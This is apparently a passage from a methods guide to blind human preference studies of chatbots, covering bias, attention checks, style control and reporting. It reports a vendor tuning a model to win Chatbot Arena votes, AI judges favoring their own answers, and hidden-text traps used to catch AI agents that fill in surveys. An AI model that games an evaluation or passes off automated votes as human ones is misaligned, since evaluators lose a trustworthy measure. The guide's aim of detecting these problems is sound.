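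The only published figure for people appears to be informal. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers behind the classifier were right 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves. That is far below the classifier's 97% and somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing. The university doesn't say how many people tried or how many texts they read, so the figure is a weak basis for any estimate.

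Much more research covers whether people can tell AI text from human text, which is a different skill. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably do this with news articles. But *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports 87.6% accuracy for expert annotators over about 9,000 examples. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had five frequent users of AI judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. A majority vote of five people who were each right 93% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would be about as accurate.

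Experience with chatbots therefore seems to help people notice AI writing, and it may also help them recognize particular models. An organizer can ask annotators which chatbots they use regularly, then check whether users of A or B vote differently from the other annotators.

Some study designs make it easier to recognize a model. In the chat application described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users talk with a model they chose and are occasionally offered a blind comparison between it and another model. They have just been reading the first model's answers, so they may recognize its next one. Scale AI adds a term to its ranking formula for whichever model was already in the conversation.

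Arena discards votes from conversations in which the voter tries to find out which model is answering. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* put these at less than 4% of votes in July 2025. This filter can't detect voters who recognize a model by its style without asking. Voters who want a particular model to win may also try to identify it, which is mainly a risk for public arenas.

Recognizing the source of an answer matters only if it changes votes. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants who could tell therapists' answers from AI answers didn't give significantly different ratings from participants who couldn't. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect, and opinions about rival AI companies may affect votes differently.

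### Asking annotators to guess the model

After the last session, the team can test its blinding by telling annotators the two models' names, showing them battles they have already judged, and asking which response came from which model. Asking earlier would encourage annotators to look for clues in the remaining battles.

Suppose each of the ten general annotators makes ten guesses and 60 of the 100 are right. If nobody could recognize the models, a result at least this far from 50 in either direction would happen about 6% of the time (two-sided p = 0.06). The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so it remains unclear whether annotators can recognize the models. One hundred guesses are too few, because even if annotators could identify the models 60% of the time, a test of this size would reach significance less than half the time. Reaching 90% power would take 263 guesses, or about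 27 per annotator, by the same planning rule used for votes.

Annotators can also guess correctly which model wrote a response without recognizing anything in it. If they believe A is the better model, they may assume that A wrote whichever response they preferred. When A really does win more often, they will be right more than half the time. Drug trials have the same problem because patients who recover tend to guess that they received the real drug. In 2010, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials stopped asking for tests based on such guesses, partly because of doubts about what the guesses mean.

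Comparing the guesses with the votes helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the 100 battles all had decisive votes and came out like this:

| Annotator's vote | Guessed right | Guessed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred A's response | 45 | 11 | 56 |
| Preferred B's response | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The annotators guessed right in 80% of the battles where they had preferred A's response, but in only 34% of those where they had preferred B's. In 74 of the 100 battles, they said the response they preferred came from A. People who guessed only from their preferences would average 50% across these two groups. These annotators averaged 57%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 66%, so there is little evidence here that they recognized the models.

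The test can also miss real recognition. An annotator who sorts the responses perfectly but attaches the wrong names scores zero, which cancels out a colleague's perfect score in the combined total. The team should check each person's score and treat a score far below half as a warning too. It could also show annotators responses from two different battles and ask whether the same model wrote both, which they can answer without knowing any names.

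If some annotators seem to recognize the models, the team can recalculate A's score without those annotators' judgments. If the score barely changes, that suggests recognition had little effect on it.

### AI judges that prefer their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI judge's preference can persist when names are hidden. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names.

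A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared its ranking with the other seven judges' rankings of the same answer. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is two places. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

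For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the rankings with every answer's author shown. The judges' bias toward their own answers hardly changed, from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them. When names were hidden, the judges may have recognized their own writing, or they may have the same idea of a good answer when they judge as when they write.

This doesn't show that names are harmless. Suppose the name "Claude" made all eight judges move Claude's answers up by one place. The rank Claude gives itself and the average rank the other judges give it would both rise by one, so the measured bias would stay the same. The method therefore misses any effect of reputation that the judges share, which is the kind most likely to distort a ranking.

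The study provides even less evidence about people. Its results include no human rankings because the physicians' review was unfinished, and human annotators have no answers of their own in the comparison. The closest human equivalent might be someone who uses one chatbot every day and has come to think that good answers look like the ones it gives. That person could favor the chatbot's answers without recognizing them, but the study doesn't test this.

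Style imitation does matter for the AI judge that the team uses on its medical battles. Choosing a judge from a different company than models A and B may not be enough if one of them imitates the judge's style, as Kimi K3 seems to imitate Claude's.

### Being swayed by length and formatting

People favor longer responses even when they don't know which model wrote them. In Scale AI's blind comparisons, a response 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

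Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Holding back the faster response until both are ready, as recommended in the previous section, removes this clue.

Votes also vary with a response's tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify the tone of Chatbot Arena responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral responses lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

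Training can amplify such preferences. Wang and colleagues found that annotators' votes on English responses in HelpSteer3 favored longer ones. A language model trained with a reward model built on those votes then wrote responses substantially longer than any in the reward model's training data.

### Making the responses look alike

The simplest remedy is to strip out headings, bold text and lists before annotators see the responses. This stops formatting from influencing votes directly, but it does little to stop software from identifying the model (95.1% in the earlier table). It might work better against people, who may rely more on layout than on how often a model uses "such as". However, stripping the formatting can make a table of doses or a piece of code unreadable, and it denies a model credit for organizing its answer better.

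Another option is to tell the models how to write. When Sun and colleagues asked four small models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. A length limit does stop one model from winning by writing more, but it also changes what the study measures, because a model that is best with 100 words may not be best with 400. The limit makes sense if the finished product will have it too.

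Having a third model paraphrase every response is worse. The classifier still identified the original model 91.4% of the time, and the paraphrase can add or correct errors, so annotators would partly be judging the third model.

The hypothetical team leaves the responses as they are because its users will see the models' own formatting. It collects them with the settings the planned assistant will use. The settings matter because when Scale AI called OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's API, the models didn't always format their answers, and they tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

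### Style control

Instead of editing the responses, an organizer can adjust the result afterward. Style control adds measurements of style to the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the chance that A's response beats B's, the regression is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = βA − βB + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headings + γ₄ × bold

βA and βB are the natural logarithms of the models' strengths, so without the style terms this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. Each style term measures how much more of a given feature A's response has than B's, and its γ (gamma) coefficient measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. Fitting the model to the votes estimates all the coefficients together. The difference between βA and βB then estimates A's lead over B if their responses had the same length and formatting.

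LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this method there. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the length term starts as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between responses of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then put all the features on a common scale and found these coefficients:

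| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit on this scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. Formatting seems to matter much less once length is in the regression, because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) measured formatting, length and language together in about 137,000 decisive votes from the French arena compar:IA and found similar overlap. The individual coefficients are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a developer changed only one feature.

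The adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

It could also change the hypothetical team's result. Suppose A's responses are longer by half a standard deviation on average, and the team's votes give the same length coefficient of 0.249. A's 210 wins and 165 losses correspond to ln(210 / 165), or 0.241. Length accounts for about 0.5 × 0.249, or 0.125, of that. The remaining 0.117 corresponds to a 53% share of decisive votes instead of 56%, and a lead of 20 Elo points instead of 42.

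The adjusted lead is also less certain, because the regression estimates the effect of length from the same votes. The standard error grows by about 12% here, and z drops from 2.3 to 1.0. If A's responses were always longer by the same proportion, the regression couldn't separate A's quality from its length. The team also must not subtract the average from the length term, though this is a common step in preparing data. If the term always means A minus B, subtracting its average would put A's usual advantage in length back into A's strength.

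### When style is part of quality

Style control can remove some of the effect of quality along with the effect of style. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the kidney warning makes the answer longer, so some of the warning's advantage would count as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem with the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better.

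The right adjustment for style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

The case for adjusting is stronger with AI judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a similar regression to correct an automated evaluation for length, and the corrected results matched Chatbot Arena's human ranking more closely. This suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than people do.

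A small experiment can show whether annotators favor longer responses for their length alone. An editor cuts repetition from a random half of the longer responses, and a second person checks that no information is missing. If the trimmed responses win less often than the untrimmed ones, annotators are rewarding repetition. Without this experiment, the team should treat the unadjusted 56% as its estimate of what people prefer, and the adjusted 53% as a sign of how much that preference may depend on style.

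### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, which the software developer and blogger Willison reproduced, cited a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena (then called LMArena) for an "experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. But Meta released a different version to the public, and it ranked 32nd when the site tested it a few days later.

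LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), these battles showed longer, more heavily formatted responses with frequent emoticons.

The votes were blind, so the model's success didn't depend on Meta's reputation. But Meta had tuned the model to please the kind of people who vote, and hiding the model's name doesn't keep that tuning from affecting their votes.

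Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, but the gap between 5th and 32nd suggests that length and formatting explain only part of its success. Its tone may have helped, but emojis probably didn't, since their coefficient in Chen and colleagues' regression was almost zero (−0.004). The tuning may also have made the answers more useful for the kinds of prompts that visitors write.

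The hypothetical team can guard against a similar surprise by confirming that it will be able to use the studied versions of A and B in the assistant.

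## Piloting, checking and reporting the study

The hypothetical team should run a pilot before collecting any of the main study's 740 votes, because it can't fix votes cast under confusing instructions. It sets aside 20 general prompts and 10 medical prompts that won't appear in the main study. All ten general annotators judge the same 20 battles, and all three physicians judge the same 10.

Having ten people vote on the same battle shows where the instructions fail. A nine-to-one split may mean that one person missed something, while a five-to-five split probably means that people are applying different standards. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a similar pilot, in which six annotators labeled the same German TikTok comments. All six agreed that one comment was about immigrants, but they split four to two over whether it portrayed them negatively. Revised instructions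 would have to explain what counts as negative.

The annotators vote alone and then discuss the comparisons they disagreed on. Some disagreements come from a misunderstanding, for example when three people call a tie because both recipes would work and the rest vote for the one that gives an oven temperature. The team can fix this with a clearer rule. Other disagreements come from taste, such as whether a joke is funny. The team should leave those alone, because persuading everyone to adopt the majority's taste would raise agreement but make the votes less representative of users.

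The team then revises the instructions and tests them on ten new battles, because the annotators already know what their colleagues think of the old ones. Some disagreement will remain. Kunilovskaya and colleagues held pilot rounds and long group discussions before coding papers for their survey, but two coders still gave the same answer only 79% of the time.

A pilot also shows how long a battle takes and roughly how often people call ties. With only 20 prompts, it's too small to show which model is ahead, and its votes don't count toward the final result.

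### Rules to fix before voting starts

Once a team has seen the scores, it can always find a reason to drop inconvenient votes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, for incomplete responses, failed attention checks and other unusual behavior. That may have been justified, but 16% of the hypothetical team's 375 decisive votes is 60 votes, and model A leads by only 45. The team therefore writes down these rules before the main study and doesn't change them afterward:

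1. The main results are A's half-vote scores on the general and medical battles, reported separately.
2. If an annotator skips a battle for lack of knowledge, a colleague judges it. If the prompt or a response is faulty, the battle leaves the study.
3. The team excludes an annotator only for failing at least two of three attention checks and showing another sign of carelessness, such as voting too fast to have read the responses. Disagreeing with colleagues is not a sign of carelessness.
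4. Colleagues judge an excluded annotator's battles again, so that the set of prompts stays the same.
5. The team reports the result both with and without the excluded votes.

*Play Favorites* (2025) used a version of the fourth rule and had other annotators redo the work of anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) followed the fifth rule and reported its main results under three different exclusion criteria, which left between 156 and 165 respondents. This showed that the choice of criterion hardly affected the results.

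### Checks during and after collection

The team checks ties, skips and times after every session, while it can still correct problems. To check each annotator's self-consistency, the team repeats five battles from their first session in their last, with the sides swapped. The team can run all these checks without knowing which model wrote which response.

| Check | Bad reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|
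| Ties per annotator | Below 10% or above 40% of 60 votes, when the average is 25% | Read the person's reasons and go over the definition of a tie again |
| Skips per annotator | One physician skips 30% of battles and another skips none | Ask what the first one lacks, and have a colleague recheck the other's hardest battles |
| Agreement by type of prompt | About 35% on one type, when the average is 59% | Clarify the instructions if people misread them; if tastes differ, report it |
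| Time per battle | Many votes come too fast for anyone to have read both responses | Compare the person's fast votes with colleagues' votes and ask how they work |
| Repeated battles | People give the same vote little more than a third of the time | Stop and find out whether the task is unclear or the responses are nearly equal |
| Result without each annotator | A's lead disappears when one person is left out | Report both scores and recruit more annotators |

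The limits for ties are wide because they apply to ten annotators. With the usual 95% range (14% to 36% here), even if all ten were careful, there would be a 40% chance that at least one fell outside it by luck. The wider limits reduce that chance to about 5%. The 35% in the agreement row is the agreement expected if the annotators voted at random with their usual mix of answers. A type of prompt with only 20 shared battles has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so this check can find only large problems.

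Voting time is harder to interpret. Two 300-word responses take about two and a half minutes to read at a typical adult speed, so a vote after 30 seconds may be careless, or the annotator may have reasonably stopped early because one response was obviously broken. Rettig and Blom (2024) found in a German survey panel that speed was strongly linked to attention, but that a fixed cutoff was unsuitable as the only test. In *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, people who failed trap questions answered faster and also gave more non-answers. An annotator who is very fast and also chooses ties or skips unusually often is therefore more worrying than one who is only fast.

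Published figures for how often annotators repeat their own votes range from 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* to more than 90% in *PARIKSHA*, which repeated 10% of its comparisons with the sides swapped. If the team's annotators do so about 70% of the time, the 59% agreement between different people is not a concern. Five repeats are too few to estimate one person's consistency reliably, so the team should pool all 50.

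Leaving out one annotator moves A's general score by a ninth of the gap between that person's score and the overall 54.5%. The shift should usually be about one point. If one annotator scored A at 74%, the other nine would average 52.3%, and leaving that person out would lower z from 2.3 to about 1.1. This would show that A's lead depends on that person's votes, but it wouldn't be a reason to delete them.

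Chen and colleagues ran the same check on a much larger scale, using votes from Chatbot Arena. The most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of the votes studied, but leaving those voters out lowered the monthly rise in "both bad" votes only from 1.71 to 1.65 percentage points. Rankings can be more fragile. Chen and colleagues cite work by Huang, Shen and colleagues showing that dropping a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

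### A worked check for order effects

Suppose 215 of the 375 decisive general votes went to the response on the left and 160 to the one on the right. The left-hand share is 57%, and the usual test gives:

z = (215 − 160) / √375 ≈ 2.8

If annotators had no preference for a side, a result this far from even would happen only about once in 200 studies. The team therefore has an order effect. Splitting the votes by A's position shows its size:

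| Position of A's response | Decisive votes | A wins | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 188 | 119 | 63% |
| Right | 187 | 91 | 49% |
| Both | 375 | 210 | 56% |

Randomizing sides keeps the left-side bias from favoring either model on average, but the bias still shrinks the measured margin between them. The figures are consistent with about 15% of decisive votes going to the left whatever the responses contained. Without those votes, A's share would have been about 57% instead of 56%. With the smaller margin, the team needs about 37% more votes to detect A's lead with the same reliability.

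The team should first look for individuals who nearly always choose the left response. Each annotator casts only about 37 decisive votes, so one person choosing the left 57% of the time could easily be chance, but 33 times out of 37 would suggest a real bias. If the preference is spread across the group, the interface can keep the voting buttons locked until the annotator has scrolled to the end of both responses.

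Unless a team randomizes the position of each response, it can't tell an order effect from a difference in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators preferred the second response more often than the first, by 5.1%. The paper suggests that the response they read last may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

### Attention checks

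An attention check is an item with a known right answer, mixed in with the real ones. The simplest kind tells the annotator which button to press. It catches people who don't read at all, but passing it doesn't require comparing anything. *Play Favorites* used deliberately damaged responses, which suit pairwise studies better. If one response is missing its second half, an attentive annotator will vote for the other.

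Another kind shows the same response twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this in a study where people rated the similarity of two responses, and 46 of the 48 ratings for identical pairs were the highest possible. In a battle, the right answer would be a tie, so these items also catch people who invent preferences. The hypothetical team gives each annotator two damaged pairs and one identical pair.

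How many failures to allow matters as much as the items. Suppose a careful annotator slips on 5% of checks, while a careless one presses one of the five buttons at random:

| Rule with three checks | Careful annotators excluded | Random clickers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude after one failure | 14% | 99% |
| Exclude after two failures | 0.7% | 90% |

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) placed three checks in each set of 30 posts and excluded people's answers after two failures. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* required 80% accuracy in its qualification test and excluded someone who got two of three checks right, so in effect it allowed no mistakes. The researchers also excluded a candidate who passed the checks but agreed with the others barely more than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.13 on whether comments were negative. Attention checks can't detect someone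 who reads carefully but misunderstands the task, which is one reason to run the pilot first.

When most people fail a check, the task may be at fault. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check the researchers meant to be simple and visible, despite a bonus for passing. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowd workers were unsuitable for subjective judgments of long texts.

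Written reasons are a useful supplement because they show whether the annotator noticed what was in the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset, asked for a reason with 28% of votes. It removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality checks.

### Removing honest minority views

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested the practice of excluding the annotators who agree least with the rest. They used two datasets in which other checks had already identified the careless annotators, 19 of 123 people in one and 40 of 207 in the other. They ranked everyone with three common measures of reliability, including average kappa, and removed people starting with the lowest ranked.

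The filters often removed honest people who disagreed. On one dataset, no filter separated careful from careless annotators better than removing nobody. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators did the least harm. Removing more moved the average answers away from those of the honest annotators. In a study with ten annotators, removing one person removes 10%.

Most careless annotators had answer patterns much like everyone else's, but those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most popular answer can still agree with colleagues quite well, so looking for a person who votes "both good" 50 times in a row is safer than looking for one who disagrees. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating careless annotators from groups with different opinions, and warns that traditional models can make good annotators look bad when opinions differ systematically.

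Attention checks can also bias a sample. Rettig and Blom found that attention varied with age, gender, education and the device people used, so removing inattentive people changes the makeup of the sample. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow found that preferences between models differ most by age, so a strict filter that removes many young people could change how the models rank. The team should compare the people it excludes with those it keeps.

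### When annotators use AI

An annotator can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. The vote then reflects a model's preference instead of a person's, and if the chatbot runs on one of the models being compared, it may favor that model's responses.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for AI agents that fill in surveys on their own. Five worked well, including unusual typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and questions that reveal superhuman abilities. An ordinary attention check was not among the five. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, reached through the recruiting company CloudResearch. Among people who took the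 survey in person, the share was 2.4%.

One agent, designed by someone who knew the tests, passed every test it attempted, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, when participants earned $1. So fully automated annotators seem manageable on the better platforms. People who do the survey themselves but ask a chatbot for help could be more common, and the tests may miss them. In a pilot on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though this doesn't prove they used AI.

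*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Two-thirds of those who took precautions had warned workers not to use AI, but the paper notes that a warning may also give workers the idea of using it. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

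*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) explains that a program that detects AI writing has almost nothing to work with when the answer is a single choice. Its method instead gives workers credit for information that an AI model's answers don't already provide. A team could do a rough version of this by comparing each annotator's votes with a chatbot's and with colleagues'. If an annotator matches the chatbot 95% of the time and colleagues 59% of the time, the team should ask how that person works.

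*Whose Assessment of Distress?* forbade AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied a post. The hypothetical team can do the same for its general annotators. Its physicians are allowed to search for facts, so copying a drug's name is not evidence that they broke the rules. The team also records how people type their one-sentence reasons, to provide data for the typing test.

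### Comparing results collected months apart

Even careful annotators may judge differently a year later. Chen and colleagues' November 2026 study of rising standards starts from a public log of about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles. By August 2024, the same pair of unchanged models was 17.8 percentage points more likely to get a "both bad" vote than in May 2023.

Hiring new annotators wouldn't avoid this, because newcomers were already harsher in their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Voters also didn't become harsher just after seeing a strong model, so the order of battles doesn't seem to be the cause. People apparently arrive with higher standards as AI improves elsewhere.

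The stronger model's share of decisive votes was stable through 2024, and the 95% interval for the whole change was about two points either way. The share had fallen in the first months of data, starting in May 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models. The votes also don't show whether voters demanded more or just noticed more faults. The voters were volunteers who wrote their own prompts, and paid annotators judging a fixed set of prompts may change more slowly.

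Suppose the hypothetical team repeats its general study after six months with the same responses, and its annotators change as fast as Arena's voters did. "Both bad" votes would rise by about 10 percentage points, and decisive votes would fall from 75% to 65%. If A still won 56% of decisive votes, its half-vote score would fall only slightly, from 54.5% to 53.9%, but the extra "both bad" votes would make it look as if both models had become worse. The team would also need 577 battles to get 375 decisive votes again.

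Decisive votes between the same models can therefore be compared across months, but "both bad" votes and ratings are much less comparable. To measure the change, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in every round, and note that saved prompts with their original responses would be a stricter reference. The team could include 100 old battles in the new study and compare the old and new "both bad" shares. If the share is about 20%, the margin of error for the change will be 8 to 11 points, so the team could detect a shift of 15 points but not one of 5.

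### What published studies leave out

Kunilovskaya and colleagues show how often papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 gave the details a reader needs. The figures are shares of annotation tasks:

| Detail stated | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 87% | 92% |
| Number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
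| Whether annotators were paid | 37% | 63% |
| Training of annotators | 13% | 21% |
| Guidelines detailed enough to reuse | 20% | 40% |

Most papers report broadly who the annotators were, but over the whole period more than a third didn't report how many there were, and about 60% gave no measure of agreement. Some of those tasks had only one annotator per item, so agreement couldn't be measured. There was no clear jump in reporting after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

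An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details from the papers. In a test sample, it matched the researchers' agreed answers 84% of the time on the measure of agreement, 72% on the number of annotators and 59% on where the annotators came from, so small differences in the table mean little. The true rates may also be lower than those in the table, because the search favored papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract.

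### What to report

Readers who want to count ties differently or leave out a voter need the individual votes as well as the summary figures. Chen and colleagues could study rising standards only because LMSYS had published Arena's individual votes with dates and coded voter identities. The log contained no prompts or responses, so they couldn't compare verdicts on identical prompts. Excluded votes are worth publishing too. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered for their study of careless annotators, only two still had what they needed.

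The hypothetical team publishes the following, after removing personal details from the prompts:

1. The exact version and settings of each model, and the dates when the team collected the responses.
2. Every prompt with both responses as annotators saw them, the type and source of each prompt, and how the team chose it.
3. The number of annotators in each group, how the team recruited, trained and paid them, and their languages, qualifications and regular chatbots.
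4. The full instructions and buttons, and what changed after the pilot.
5. How many votes each battle received, which vote counted, and the largest share of votes from one person.
6. How the team hid the models' names, which responses it edited, and how well annotators guessed the models afterward.
7. The dates of voting, and the results of the attention checks, repeated battles and order check.
8. The number of wins for each model, "both good" votes, "both bad" votes and skips, separately for general and medical battles.
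9. The formula for the score and its margin of error, and the number of votes the team had planned. If it could not afford enough votes, it should call the study underpowered, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends, and not present the models as equal.
10. Raw agreement and kappa from before anyone settled disputes, with the number of shared battles.
11. The exclusion rules, the date when the team fixed them, how many people and votes they removed, and the result without them.
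12. A file with one row for every vote, including excluded, repeated and second votes. Each row gives codes for the battle and the annotator, the model on each side, the vote, the written reason, the start and end times, and whether the vote counted toward the result.
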